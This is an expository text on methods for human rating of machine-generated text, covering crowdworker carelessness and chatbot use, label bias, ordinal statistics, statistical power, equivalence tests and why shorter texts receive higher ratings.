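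Researchers usually pay by the task, which rewards speed. Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021), in *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, paid $0.20 for rating a story of up to 150 words, or about $14 an hour for someone who took 50 seconds. One worker averaged 22 seconds, or about $33 an hour. Higher pay is fairer but doesn't remove this incentive, since the fastest worker still earns the most per hour.

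Karpinska and colleagues wanted to know how far they could trust such workers. They took 200 writing prompts from a Reddit forum, each with a story by a forum member, and had GPT-2 write stories for the same prompts. Three workers rated each story from 1 to 5 for grammar, coherence, relevance to the prompt and how enjoyable it was. No worker could take part in more than one experiment.

In the first four experiments, workers saw only the human stories, and the team tightened the entry rules step by step. Requiring an approval rate above 90% and at least 1,000 approved tasks made little difference. The average grammar score was 4.05 with no rules and 3.91 with both. An approval rate is weak evidence of a worker's quality because researchers seldom reject work. Karpinska and colleagues cite an estimate that 95% of workers had a rate of 98% or higher.

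Restricting the task to workers in English-speaking countries helped more, raising agreement on grammar from 0.05 to 0.21 on Krippendorff's alpha, though that is still poor. Workers elsewhere with equally good records rated the same stories 3.45 for coherence, while three groups from English-speaking countries rated them between 3.92 and 4.11.

But a location rule only checks where a computer appears to be, which a worker can disguise. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes evidence that many apparent bots are people in other countries who speak little English and fill in surveys for money. A short English test would catch more of them, at least if they took it without a chatbot's help.

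Readers of a published study often can't tell which entry rules the raters had to meet. Karpinska and colleagues reviewed 45 papers from 2018 to 2020 that used Mechanical Turk to evaluate generated text. In 32 of them, the authors didn't mention any entry rules, and in 35 they didn't state the pay.

### Attention checks, working times and random order

An attention check is a question whose right answer is obvious to anyone who reads it. Usually it tells the worker which option to choose, such as "strongly agree". *Increasing Rigor in Online Health Surveys Through the Reduction of Fraudulent Data* also describes "speed bump" questions, which take some reasoning. For example, if a man couldn't lift his son because he was so weak, who was weak?

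Attention checks catch random clicking and simple scripts, but they miss workers who watch for the checks and skim everything else. The checks also add mental effort, make surveys longer and may change how people answer, according to *Learning to Pay Attention* (2026). In a rating study, a worker looking out for tricks may read every text more suspiciously than an ordinary reader would.

A researcher could instead slip in a paragraph with its words in random order, which any careful rater would give the lowest score. This tests attention to the texts themselves, although one terrible text may lead raters to score the others higher.

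Working time can also help identify careless raters, but the times Mechanical Turk reported were often far too long, because some workers opened many tasks at once and then did them one after another. One worker averaged 22 seconds a story, but the platform reported 360. Karpinska and colleagues instead measured the time between submissions and removed the ratings of everyone whose median was under 40 seconds. This removed about 42% of the ratings on average, ranging from 20% to 72% across experiments.

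In one experiment, the removal raised the average coherence rating of the human stories from 3.92 to 4.33. This increase is almost twice the gap that Ueoka and colleagues reported between altered and real texts.

The minimum time for accepting a rating has to suit the text. Forty seconds is lenient for a 150-word story with four questions, but a careful reader can judge a single sentence in a few seconds, so careless raters are much harder to identify by their speed. A long time doesn't prove that a worker was careful either, because they may have been doing something else.

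Showing texts in random order protects the comparison against fatigue and the influence of the previous text. If all the generated texts came last, tired raters might mark them differently for that reason alone. Shuffling spreads such effects evenly across the conditions, but it doesn't catch careless raters, and their answers shrink the differences between conditions just as much as they would without shuffling.

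### Repeating the task and changing the raters

Karpinska and colleagues ran the human stories past three new groups of workers on three weekdays, with the strictest entry rules each time. They then gave GPT-2's stories to a separate group, and after that had another group rate both stories for each prompt side by side. Finally, three English teachers rated all the stories. The average scores were:

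| Raters and texts | Grammar | Coherence | Relevance | Enjoyment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers, human stories, day 1 | 4.00 | 4.11 | 3.71 | 3.37 |
| Workers, human stories, day 2 | 3.86 | 3.92 | 3.71 | 3.73 |
| Workers, human stories, day 3 | 3.98 | 4.05 | 3.46 | 3.42 |
| Workers, GPT-2 stories alone | 3.94 | 3.82 | 3.44 | 3.42 |
| Workers, side by side: human | 3.83 | 3.83 | 3.49 | 3.48 |
| Workers, side by side: GPT-2 | 3.82 | 3.39 | 2.70 | 2.99 |
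| Teachers, human stories | 4.50 | 4.38 | 3.82 | 3.69 |
| Teachers, GPT-2 stories | 4.56 | 3.73 | 2.54 | 2.96 |

The stories were the same on all three days, but the average relevance rating fell by 0.25 on the third day and the average enjoyment rating varied by 0.36. Agreement between raters on grammar was 0.21 on the first day and slightly worse than chance on the second. A researcher who compared GPT-2's stories with the human-written ones, using the second day's ratings for the latter, would have found GPT-2 slightly ahead on grammar and almost level on coherence.

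The result changed when workers saw the stories together, with GPT-2's average 0.79 below that of the human stories for relevance and 0.44 below for coherence. Karpinska and colleagues suggest that workers who see only incoherent stories rate them more generously, and that showing a human story beside each one corrects this. The GPT-2 and human stories still scored about the same for grammar, as they did with the teachers, because GPT-2's grammar was generally good.

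The teachers found even larger differences without seeing the stories in pairs. Their expertise is one likely reason. Another is that the same three teachers rated the human stories first and GPT-2's a week later, so they had a standard to compare with. The workers who rated only GPT-2's stories didn't, so we can't tell from this experiment how much of the teachers' advantage came from their training.

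For coherence, relevance and enjoyment, the workers' side-by-side gaps were 60% to 70% as wide as the teachers'. The formula above predicts gaps of this size if somewhat more than a third of the workers' ratings were careless, which is fairly close to the share that the time limit removed. The match may be a coincidence, since the teachers could also have been better judges.

The teachers said they needed 10 to 20 stories before their scores settled, while most workers rated only one or two. Practice texts and a minimum number of texts per rater would therefore help. The teachers cost only moderately more than Mechanical Turk workers, at $187.50 versus $144 for 200 stories. Three certified teachers from the freelance platform Upwork cost $262.50 for 200 stories, and they also rated the human stories significantly higher on everything but grammar.

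### How little a short training helped

If practice improves ratings, it might also help people recognise machine-made text. Clark and colleagues tested this with stories that began "Once upon a time", local news articles and recipes. Each worker judged five texts of at least 100 words. Untrained workers were right 57.9% of the time with GPT-2. With GPT-3, their accuracy was at chance for every kind of text (48% for stories, 51% for news and 50% for recipes).

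The GPT-3 group answered "human" about two-thirds of the time, although humans wrote only half the texts. The workers mostly cited spelling, grammar and style to explain their choices, but they sometimes disagreed about whether a feature pointed to a human or a machine.

The researchers then tried three short trainings on 1,170 new workers. Accuracy was 52% after written advice on what to look for, 53% after practice with pairs of human and machine texts, and 55% after three practice texts, each followed by the right answer and an explanation. Only the last was significantly better than no training, and even that improvement was not significant within any one kind of text. Workers given this training based twice as large a share of their reasons on content, so it changed what they paid attention to without making them much better at telling human from machine text.

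Careless work doesn't easily explain these results. Clark and colleagues asked workers to explain their answers and rejected 18.6% of participants, for reasons such as copying their explanation from the task or contradicting their own rating.

These accuracy figures come from tests of GPT-2 and GPT-3, which are now obsolete. Later work suggests that untrained crowdworkers still do badly but that longer experience can help a great deal. Trained raters in the study by Ippolito and colleagues had already recognised GPT-2's text 71.4% of the time, and the frequent users of language models in the study by Russell and colleagues did even better with much newer models. A researcher who wants to know whether readers can detect a text should therefore ask raters how often they use language models, since approval rate and country don't show this.

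### What raters should be told

Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues (2024), in *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, showed crowdworkers pairs of texts, one by a person and one by GPT-4o, Claude 2 or a small Llama model. Each pair was two news summaries, two persuasive paragraphs, or a Wikipedia introduction and a machine's rewording of it. One group of workers saw no labels, guessed which text a person had written, and said which they preferred. Others saw correct labels, or swapped labels that they didn't know were swapped. The team collected 16,200 judgments.

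Without labels, workers guessed wrong 49.9% of the time on the reworded introductions, 43.1% on the summaries and 50.1% on the persuasive paragraphs. Zhu and colleagues conclude that people could not tell the texts apart. That is slightly too strong for the summaries, where an error rate of 43.1% over about 1,800 judgments is clearly better than guessing. The machine summaries averaged 44 words and the human ones 36, which may have helped workers identify some of them.

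The labels had a much larger effect. The table gives the share of judgments that favoured the text a person had actually written:

| Labels | Introductions | Summaries | Persuasive paragraphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 45.0% | 48.9% |
| Correct | 64.8% | 60.8% | 63.7% |
| Swapped | 31.6% | 23.5% | 31.6% |

A correct label raised the human text's share of preferences by 15 or 16 percentage points. (The gain of "over 30%" in the paper's summary is relative to the starting share.) Workers preferred a machine-made summary 76.5% of the time when it was labelled as human-written.

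Zhu and colleagues suspect that human ego contributes to the preference for text labelled human, but say this needs further research. Carelessness could also explain some of the preference. A worker who has read neither text can still pick the one labelled human, and the team accepted workers with approval rates as low as 80% and discarded only answers that took under 20 seconds. Under either explanation, a rating study should hide the source of each text, including indirect clues such as a program's name or different formatting.

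Whether to tell raters that some of the texts are machine-generated depends on the study's purpose. In a study of quality, telling them beforehand may lead them to look for signs of a machine instead of judging the writing, so it is better to tell them afterwards. In a study of detection, they need to know beforehand, because the readers of interest usually already suspect that a text might be machine-generated.

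Not telling raters that software wrote some of the texts can also affect their scores. The teachers in Karpinska and colleagues' study did not know that software had written half of the stories, and spent time trying to work out what the author could have meant by GPT-2's stranger sentences. Readers who try that hard to make sense of a text may score it higher than they would if they knew its source. Two studies of the same texts could therefore get different averages because of one sentence in the instructions, so researchers should publish the exact wording.

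### Answers from language models

The usual checks depend on careless work looking careless. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes an automated respondent that gave coherent answers and passed nearly all of a wide range of quality checks, including logic puzzles.

This shows that such a program is possible, but it doesn't show that many are in use. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues object in *Reply to Westwood* (2026) that Westwood's program only completed surveys it was given, which is much easier than keeping up a convincing account on a platform that tracks its members over time. Rothschild has advised Prolific and one of his co-authors works there, but the distinction is sound. It also separates automated respondents from people who ask a chatbot for help, which is a more ordinary problem.

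Estimates of how common careless answers are vary widely. In a mid-2025 survey about drones, Xu and Malkin (2026, *A Penny for Your Prompts*) flagged participants as suspicious if they copied the questions and pasted in text from elsewhere, or if they admitted using a language model. These were 8% of participants on Prolific and 84% on Mechanical Turk.

Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, looked for fully automated respondents on seven platforms. The share of respondents who failed at least one of their five best tests ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on Mechanical Turk. Among people who took the survey in person, 2.4% failed at least one, which was not significantly different from the Prolific figure.

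Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports a lower estimate from a study that Prolific funded. The study flagged under 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but 16% of those from Mechanical Turk. Westwood objects that outsiders can't verify this because Prolific hasn't released its detection tool to them. The three studies measured different things, but Mechanical Turk did worst in each.

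Older safeguards don't help much against chatbot use. Everyone in Xu and Malkin's survey, including the suspected chatbot users, had an approval rate above 98%. The suspected users took a median of about ten minutes and the others about six, so a minimum time would not have caught them. Yet in Velutharambath and colleagues' survey of researchers, 28 of the 44 who had noticed AI-written answers named unusually fast work as a sign. A comprehension question was more useful in Xu and Malkin's survey, where only 67% of the suspected users answered it correctly, compared with 91% of the others. Xu and Malkin suggest that some suspected users may have used the chatbot only for written answers and clicked through the other questions carelessly.

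Zhang and colleagues' most effective test analysed how people typed. Other tests used instructions in transparent text, which only software would read. The typing test can't be used on a rating task done entirely by clicking, so researchers should occasionally ask raters to type a reason for their rating. *Detecting the corruption of online questionnaires by artificial intelligence* notes that such written reasons were until recently the recommended check because bots wrote them badly. Language models write them well, so how a reason was typed is now better evidence than what it says.

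Most of this evidence comes from surveys and may overstate the problem for ratings, because someone who only has to click a number from 1 to 5 saves little effort by consulting a chatbot. But an automated respondent would complete a rating task like any other task.

A language model's scores could do more harm than random clicking, which mainly hides differences. Zhang and colleagues asked participants how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys. Respondents who failed the tests averaged 2.47 and the rest 1.04. Removing the failures cut the Mechanical Turk average from 2.33 to 1.22, much closer to the 0.86 average among people surveyed in person. One would expect an especially large gap on a question about AI use, but language models could also have consistent preferences about prose, which would favour one condition over another.

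High agreement between raters would not rule out AI use, because several workers who use the same model may give similar scores. Xu and Malkin found that suspected AI answers resembled one another more than human answers did. AI use could cause serious error in a detection study. Desai and colleagues found that current models recognise machine-written documents far better than most people do, so a few workers who pass the question on to a chatbot could make it seem that ordinary readers recognised the machine-written text.

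Some researchers now openly use language models as raters. The study of AI-like writing style with the long list of things to ignore used a model to judge fluency. *Simulating Public Opinion* describes a similar practice in survey research, "silicon sampling", in which models stand in for respondents. A model can score thousands of texts without the fatigue that affects human raters, but it has its own biases, including about text length. To use its scores as evidence of what human readers would notice, researchers need to check that they match people's ratings of a sample of the same texts.

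## How ratings are turned into a comparison between kinds of text

After removing careless answers, a researcher often has a few hundred ratings from 1 to 5 for each kind of text. Most researchers average the ratings for each kind and test whether the averages differ. This comparison is harder than it looks because the numbers are labels for categories, and many of them come from the same texts and the same people.

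### Ordered categories

A text rated 4 is better than one rated 3 and worse than one rated 5, but the scale doesn't define how much better or worse. Syiem and Velloso (2026), in *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions*, point out that one could relabel five such ratings A to E, or 1, 2, 7, 16 and 41, without losing any information.

Averages, however, depend on the numbers assigned to the ratings. Suppose one set of texts gets only 4s, and another gets half 3s and half 5s. Both average 4, because an ordinary average treats every step on the scale as equal. But if raters reserve the 5 for exceptional writing, the step from 4 to 5 might be worth twice the step from 3 to 4. Counting each 5 as a 6 would reflect that, and the mixed set would then rank higher, with an average of 4.5. If the step from 3 to 4 is the bigger one, the set with only 4s ranks higher. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022),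 in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, cite a survey in which 31 of 38 papers on text generation assumed equal steps and only one justified the assumption.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky also prove that averages can reverse a rater's preference even if the steps are equal, because all texts within a step get the same score. For example, a rater might judge quality on a continuous scale from 0 to 5 and round up. If one program's texts are all worth 3.1, they all get a 4. If half of another program's texts are worth 3.0 and half 4.0, they get 3s and 4s. The second program's texts are better on average (3.5 against 3.1) but get a lower average rating (3.5 against 4). This can only happen when the two programs differ by less than one point in true quality, as they usually do in watermark studies.

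To see whether this matters in practice, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky had people rate stories by people and by four sizes of GPT-3. They expected raters to prefer each larger model to the next smaller one, and to prefer human stories to the smallest model's but not to the largest model's. Average ratings on a five-point scale matched only two of these five expectations. All five held when raters instead estimated how likely they were to prefer one source to another. The expectations were informed guesses, so this result is only suggestive.

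*Crowd-sourcing NLG Data* (2016) reports mean ratings of crowdworkers' texts and cites methodologists who defend averaging, holding that researchers can use such statistics "with no fear of coming to the wrong conclusion". Defenders point to studies since the 1930s in which standard tests remained accurate although the data broke their assumptions. This is plausible, since averages of several hundred ratings follow nearly the same bell curve from sample to sample, however the individual ratings are distributed.

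Liddell and Kruschke, in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, disagree. They show that averaging can produce false alarms, hide real differences and even reverse the order of two groups, and that analysing the averages gives no sure way to detect these errors. The two sides are partly addressing different questions, because the defenders' evidence mainly concerns whether a test gives the right p-value for a difference between averages. Whether that difference reflects a difference in quality depends on the spacing of the categories, and collecting more ratings doesn't help with that. Syiem and Velloso report that the dispute is mostly about scores that combine several questions, and that researchers largely agree that answers to a single question, such as a naturalness rating, shouldn't be averaged.

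The choice of method often makes little difference. Syiem and Velloso reanalysed a study of virtual reality training that had compared averages and found no differences in how demanding four kinds of training felt. They found two differences using a model for ordered categories, but they had made 27 comparisons (three kinds of training against the fourth, on nine questions), and chance alone would produce one or two significant results among that many.

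Schnuerch, Haaf and colleagues (2022), in *Meaningful Comparisons With Ordinal-Scale Items*, take the middle position that comparing averages is meaningful if one condition has at least as large a share of answers as the other at or above every point on the scale. In an invented example, 100 marines and 100 students say how often they feel sad, from 1 (never) to 5 (always). The students have the higher average, 3.62 against 2.75, but 30 marines and only 20 students answer "always", because the marines' answers cluster at both ends. Ratings of altered text could follow the same pattern if the software left most texts nearly intact and ruined a few. Researchers can make such a pattern visible by publishing how many texts got each score.

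### Scores that pile up at 5

Ueoka and colleagues did not publish those counts, but their averages and standard deviations limit what the counts could have been. The average determines how many points below 5 the ratings fell in total, and the standard deviation limits how those points were spread across the ratings. If the standard deviations describe individual whole-number ratings, then 5s made up 63% to 72% of the ratings for real texts, 57% to 70% for generated texts, and 50% to 67% for altered texts.

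When so many ratings are 5s, the scores hide differences between good texts. One can picture a rater's impression of a text as a point on a continuous line, which four cutpoints divide into the five scores. Better texts fall further to the right, but every text past the last cutpoint gets a 5.

Suppose the cutpoints between ratings are one unit apart and raters' impressions follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one unit. If the average rating is 3, improving every text by half a unit raises it to 3.48. If the average is already 4.62, the same improvement raises it to only 4.82, which is less than half the increase. A small gap in average ratings near the top of the scale can therefore reflect a fairly large difference in quality.

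In *How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (Steen and Markert, 2021), crowdworkers rated summaries from 1 to 7 for repetition. Most ratings were 7s, and the workers could not clearly separate many of the summarization programs. Ranking the summaries from best to worst was less reliable than rating them, probably because workers had to put equally good summaries in some order. For coherence, where the scores were more spread out, ranking was more reliable. A researcher who expects mostly top scores could keep using ratings but make the top score harder to earn, for instance by splitting it into "no mistakes" and "no mistakes and well written".

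### How many ratings a difference needs

Whether a study can detect a gap between two averages depends on how large the gap is compared with the spread of the scores. Researchers express this as a standardised difference, the gap divided by the typical standard deviation of the two conditions. In the 2021 study, real texts averaged 4.54 ± 0.78 and altered texts 4.32 ± 0.97, so

d = (4.54 − 4.32) / 0.88 = 0.25

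The power of a study is its chance of finding a significant difference if a difference of a given size exists. Researchers usually aim for 80% power with a 5% significance level. The number of independent ratings this takes in each condition is roughly

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the desired power. For d = 0.25, n is about 250. Generated texts averaged 4.43 ± 0.89, which makes d about 0.13 for the comparison with real texts, and n about 900. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of ratings.

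With only 125 ratings of each kind of text, a measured gap of 0.22 would just reach significance. Measured gaps vary from study to study, so if the true gap were 0.22, the measured gap would be smaller and not significant in about half of studies that size.

### Several ratings of one text, and many by one person

The formula assumes that all ratings are independent, but five ratings of the same text are not, because all five raters react to the same faults. If a text contains "negative negative feedback", most of its ratings will be low, and a study that happened to include several such texts would underrate the whole method.

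Let m be the number of ratings per text, and ρ the correlation between two people's ratings of the same text. The number of ratings needed then grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With five ratings per text and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2. For the 2021 averages, this gives:

| Comparison | Standardised difference | Independent ratings per condition | Ratings per condition, five per text | Texts per condition, five ratings each |
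|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real and altered | 0.25 | 250 | 550 | 110 |
| Real and generated | 0.13 | 900 | 2,000 | 400 |
| Altered and generated | 0.12 | 1,100 | 2,500 | 500 |

Five ratings of one text provide only as much information here as about 2.3 independent ratings, and even an unlimited number would provide only as much as 3.3. A researcher comparing conditions should therefore spend the money on more texts. Steen and Markert found in simulations that, for the same total number of ratings, giving each rater different texts always yielded more statistical power than having several people rate the same ones. Repeated ratings still help identify which individual texts failed.

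Ratings by the same person are not independent. If each person rates as many machine-generated texts as real ones, a strict rater lowers both averages equally. But raters also differ in taste, and one may be much more bothered by odd word choices than another.

Steen and Markert measured how much this matters by simulating studies of equally good programs, based on the variation between 60 real crowdworkers. Each study had 100 documents and three ratings per summary. A standard test should wrongly report a difference in 5% of such studies. When the same three people rated everything, it did so in about 40%, because their tastes looked like a difference between the programs. With 60 raters, the figure was about 8%. Abdelnabi and Fritz had only six judges, so the results may partly reflect those six people's tastes, however many sentences each one scored.

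Readers often can't check for this problem. Steen and Markert reviewed 95 studies in which people rated summaries, and only 26 fully described how many people took part and who rated what.

### A model with raters and texts in it

A cumulative-link mixed model can handle ordered scores and shared raters and texts together. It predicts the probability that a rating is k or lower:

P(rating ≤ k) = F(τₖ − βC − γL − r − t)

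- τₖ is the cutpoint between the scores k and k + 1. The researcher's software estimates all four cutpoints from the data, so the steps don't have to be equal.
- C is 1 for an altered text and 0 for a real one, and β is the difference that alteration makes to a rater's impression. A third condition needs another such term.
- L is the text's length, and γ is the effect of each extra word. Including this term is one way to control for length.
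- r is the rater's leniency, which applies to all of that person's ratings. It is negative for a strict rater.
- t is how good the text is compared with others of its condition and length. It applies to everyone who rates that text.
- F turns a position on the line into a probability, usually with a bell curve or the very similar logistic curve.

The minus signs are there because a better impression makes a low score less likely. The model is "mixed" because it estimates β and γ as fixed quantities but treats the raters and texts as random draws from larger populations. This suits a rating study, whose results are meant to apply beyond the particular crowdworkers who took part.

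Suppose an average rater gives 65% of typical real texts a 5. On a bell curve, this puts the last cutpoint at −0.39. If β is −0.25, alteration lowers the share of 5s to about 55%. A strict rater with r = −0.5 gives a 5 to about 45% of real texts and 36% of altered ones. In the model, r accounts for the strict rater's low scores, and β accounts for the difference between real and altered texts.

Steen and Markert's model accounts for each rater's preference for some programs over others, as well as how strict or lenient the rater is. Without a term for these preferences, the tastes of a few raters would still look like a difference between conditions.

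The basic model assumes that alteration shifts every impression by the same amount. This is doubtful, because a few bad replacements can ruin one text while another is unaffected. The wider spread of altered texts' scores in the 2021 study also suggests that the shift varies. Syiem and Velloso describe an extension that lets the spread differ between conditions.

Howcroft and Rieser (2021), in *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data?*, simulated rating studies to compare an ordinal model with one that treats the scores as evenly spaced. The ordinal model found true differences more often, and it was about as powerful with 50 texts as the other model was with 100. However, the simulation favoured the ordinal model, because the data came from a model of the same type. Real ratings may not fit it as well.

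*TI-StegoAlign* uses a statistical model of this type, with effects for the rater and the test item. Its ten evaluators scored each text on fluency, coherence and how well it kept the meaning of a reference text, without knowing which method had produced the text they were scoring. The researchers used Krippendorff's alpha to measure agreement between the evaluators.

### What agreement between raters measures

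Krippendorff's alpha compares the disagreement among raters with the disagreement that would arise by chance:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Shuffling all the ratings among the texts gives an estimate of the chance level. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level, and negative for agreement below it. *Beyond correlation* (2024) explains that, for ordered scores, alpha weights each disagreement by how far apart the scores are, so a 1 and a 5 for the same text count as a worse disagreement than a 1 and a 2.

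Alpha can be misleadingly low when most ratings are 5. Suppose two people rate 100 texts, and each gives 95 of them a 5 and five a 4. If they pick different texts for their 4s, they agree on 90 texts. But randomly shuffled ratings would agree about as often, so alpha is about −0.05. The raters agree that nearly all the texts are good, but alpha measures only whether they agree on which ones are slightly worse.

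Conditions can be compared reliably even when raters often disagree about single texts. In Steen and Markert's study, alpha was only 0.22 for coherence ratings. They repeatedly split the ratings into two halves with no raters or documents in common and compared each program's average score across the halves. The correlation was 0.96, because individual disagreements largely cancelled out in the averages. However, the programs' averages ranged widely, from 3.52 to 5.25 on the seven-point scale. If two conditions were only a tenth of a point apart, their order could easily differ between the halves.

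### Showing that two kinds of text are rated alike

Researchers who build watermarks usually hope to find no difference between marked and unmarked text. A p-value above 0.05 in an ordinary significance test doesn't show that raters score both alike, because a study with too few ratings would get the same result. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found 108 articles in one psychology journal that contained the words "no effect", and almost all of them concluded this from a non-significant result.

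*Data-to-text Generation by Splicing Together Nearest Neighbors*, for example, describes its new method as "on par with strong baselines" in human evaluation, after finding no significant differences with 45 texts per dataset and three ratings of each. If those 135 ratings per program were independent and had a standard deviation of 0.9, the comparison would have had roughly an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.3 points, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. When the researchers checked texts themselves, they found that the new method's texts contradicted the data table more often than those of the program that workers had rated most faithful. The two programs therefore probably differed in accuracy, even though the ratings showed no significant difference.

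To show that two conditions are rated alike, a researcher has to set a margin in advance, which is the largest difference that would still be too small to matter. The researcher then runs two one-sided tests. With a margin of 0.2 points, one test checks whether the data rule out a true difference of −0.2 or lower, and the other checks whether they rule out +0.2 or higher. If both tests are significant at the 5% level, the conditions are equivalent within the margin. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −0.2 and +0.2.

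Take the gap of 0.11 between real and generated texts in the 2021 study. The standard error, which measures the uncertainty of the gap, is

SE = √(0.78²/n + 0.89²/n)

and the 90% interval is 0.11 ± 1.645 × SE. With 200 independent ratings in each condition, it runs from −0.03 to 0.25. It includes zero but also extends past 0.2, so the study would have shown neither a difference nor equivalence. With 500 ratings, it runs from 0.023 to 0.197, which is just inside the margin. An ordinary test would also be significant, with p around 0.04. There is no contradiction, since raters can score generated text slightly lower and still by less than 0.2 points. For altered texts the measured gap of 0.22 is already outside the margin, so a larger study with the same averages couldn't show equivalence either.

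If the true difference between real and generated texts were zero, a study would need about 300 independent ratings per condition for an 80% chance of showing equivalence within 0.2 points. If the true difference were 0.11 points, it would need almost 1,100. With five ratings per text and a correlation of 0.3 between ratings of the same text, both numbers would be 2.2 times as large.

The result of an equivalence test depends heavily on the margin. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) compares two models that adjust sound recordings, using five-point ratings and a margin of 0.25. The 90% interval for the difference in ratings ran from 0.002 to 0.229, so the models counted as equivalent, but they would not have with a margin of 0.2. A researcher who sets the margin after seeing the interval can therefore choose whether the test finds equivalence.

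Researchers have justified their margins in different ways. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) uses a margin of 0.2 to compare ratings of real and modified images on a five-point scale. The margin is sensibly based on how much the average rating for real images varied between random groups of participants, but those data came from the first three of six experiments, so it was fixed in advance only for the last three. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) uses a margin of 3 points on a 100-point scale, about a fifth of a standard deviation, and also gives results for margins of 5 and 7 so that readers can apply their own standard.

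A margin that is reasonable for comparing quality may be too wide when the text hides a message. An average loss of 0.2 points could mean that one text in five drops by a single point, which few readers would mind. It could also mean that one text in twenty drops from 5 to 1, and a single unreadable text might make someone suspicious.

A study can also establish equivalence overall without establishing it for every group of texts. For *TextSeal* (2026), a watermark for language models, raters chose between watermarked and unwatermarked responses in five languages, with an equivalence margin of 5 percentage points. In 6,000 comparisons, they preferred the watermarked response 0.38 points more often than the unwatermarked one (90% interval −0.6 to 1.4). The study established equivalence for the five languages together and for four of them separately. In Arabic, with 1,000 comparisons, the difference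 was 2 points in favour of the watermark, and the equivalence test fell just short of significance (p = 0.062).

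## Why shorter texts get higher ratings

A longer text has more places where something can go wrong, and machine-written text may also get worse as it goes on, so raters can score shorter texts higher even if they don't mind length. Or they may dislike reading more. Any of these could explain why ratings fell as texts got longer in the study by Ueoka and colleagues.

That slope is a length effect, meaning any relation between a text's length and its rating. A length bias is the part of the effect that differences in quality don't explain. Lower scores for longer texts are correct if those texts really are worse, but if raters dislike length itself, they score methods that write more too low.

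### More words, more chances of a mistake

Suppose every word has a 1% chance of containing a flaw that a rater would notice. The chance that a text of n words has no flaw at all is 0.99ⁿ, which is 86% for 15 words and 67% for 40. If raters give flawless texts a 5 and all others a 4, the averages are

15 words: 0.86 × 5 + 0.14 × 4 = 4.86

40 words: 0.67 × 5 + 0.33 × 4 = 4.67

The gap of 0.19 is almost as large as the one between altered and real texts in the 2021 study, but here the same software wrote both texts to the same standard. The raters in this example are following the scale and have no prejudice against long texts. One small mistake rules out a 5 whether the text has 15 words or 40, and the rest of the text can't make up for it because the scale has nothing above 5.

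The size of the effect depends on how often flaws occur:

| Chance of a flaw per word | Average for 15 words | Average for 40 words | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 4.97 | 4.92 | 0.05 |
| 1% | 4.86 | 4.67 | 0.19 |
| 3% | 4.63 | 4.30 | 0.34 |

So extra length hurts careless writing much more than careful writing, and it widens the gap between methods. A method with a flaw rate of 0.2% beats one with a rate of 1% by 0.11 points at 15 words and by 0.25 points at 40 words.

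All of this assumes that a flaw lowers the rating of a long text as much as that of a short one, but Poliak, An and colleagues found in *Rational Inference Underlies Judgments of Grammatical Well-Formedness* that it often doesn't. In their study, 300 people rated how natural sentences of 4 to 43 words were, in eight languages. Some sentences were intact, some had words swapped once or three times, and some were completely shuffled. Among sentences with one to five such flaws, the longer ones got higher ratings in every language. A formula that used the number of flaws per word predicted the ratings far better than one that used only the number of flaws.

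If raters judged only by flaws per word, length would not affect the average rating in the example. A 40-word text has 0.4 flaws on average and a 15-word text has 0.15, but each flaw would lower the longer text's rating by only 15/40 as much, so the average reduction would be the same for both.

The five-point descriptions mention mistakes but not how densely they occur, so crowdworkers using them probably judge a text more by how many flaws it has. The kind of flaw may matter too. Poliak and colleagues argue that a sentence seems more natural the more easily a reader can work out what the writer meant. The rest of a long sentence usually makes a swapped pair of words easy to correct, but it may help less with a wrong word that changes the meaning.

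### Machine text that gets worse as it goes on

In the example, the fortieth word was no more likely to be flawed than the first, but with some language models, later words were more likely to be flawed. In standard training, a model learns to predict each word of a human-written text from the human-written words before it. When the model generates text, it continues from its own words. If one of them is odd, the model is in a situation its training didn't cover, which makes another odd word more likely. Researchers call this problem exposure bias.

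*Text Generation by Learning from Demonstrations* (Pang and He, 2020) proposes a training method called GOLD, which gives more weight to words that are already likely under the model. The model then writes a narrower range of text but makes fewer mistakes. To test this, Pang and He used two models to generate questions about passages, one with standard training and one trained with GOLD. Crowdworkers rated 736 questions of different lengths from 1 (worst) to 4 (best), and each average is based on at least 30 ratings.

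With standard training, the ratings fell once questions were longer than 14 words, but with GOLD they stayed about the same at every length. For a passage about a project named after Andy Warhol's Factory that aimed to digitise a collection, the standard model generated "what was the name of the project that was not digitize to digitize?" The GOLD model generated a clumsy but answerable question about the name of the project "that was to reference andy warhol".

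The standard model's results don't seem to come from a constant flaw rate, which would have made ratings fall with length about as steeply for questions under 14 words as for longer ones. When Pang and He gave the model human-written words to continue from, it predicted the next word no worse late in a question than early on, so the problem came from the model's own words.

The GOLD results are also evidence against the idea that the crowdworkers marked questions down just for being long, because GOLD's long questions should then have received lower ratings too. But these were single questions, so the result doesn't show how the same people would have rated a 100-word paragraph. The models are also obsolete, and current ones can easily write a sound 20-word question.

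*Probing BERT's priors with serial reproduction chains* (Yamakoshi, Griffiths and Hawkins, 2022) included human writing in a similar comparison. In this study, 1,016 people recruited on Prolific rated sentences of 11, 21 or 37 tokens from 0 ("very weird") to 100 ("completely natural"). Some sentences came from Wikipedia, and BERT had produced the others by repeatedly blanking out a random word and filling the gap, until none of the starting text was left. The longer BERT sentences scored 14 points lower than the short ones, while length made no difference to the ratings of Wikipedia sentences.

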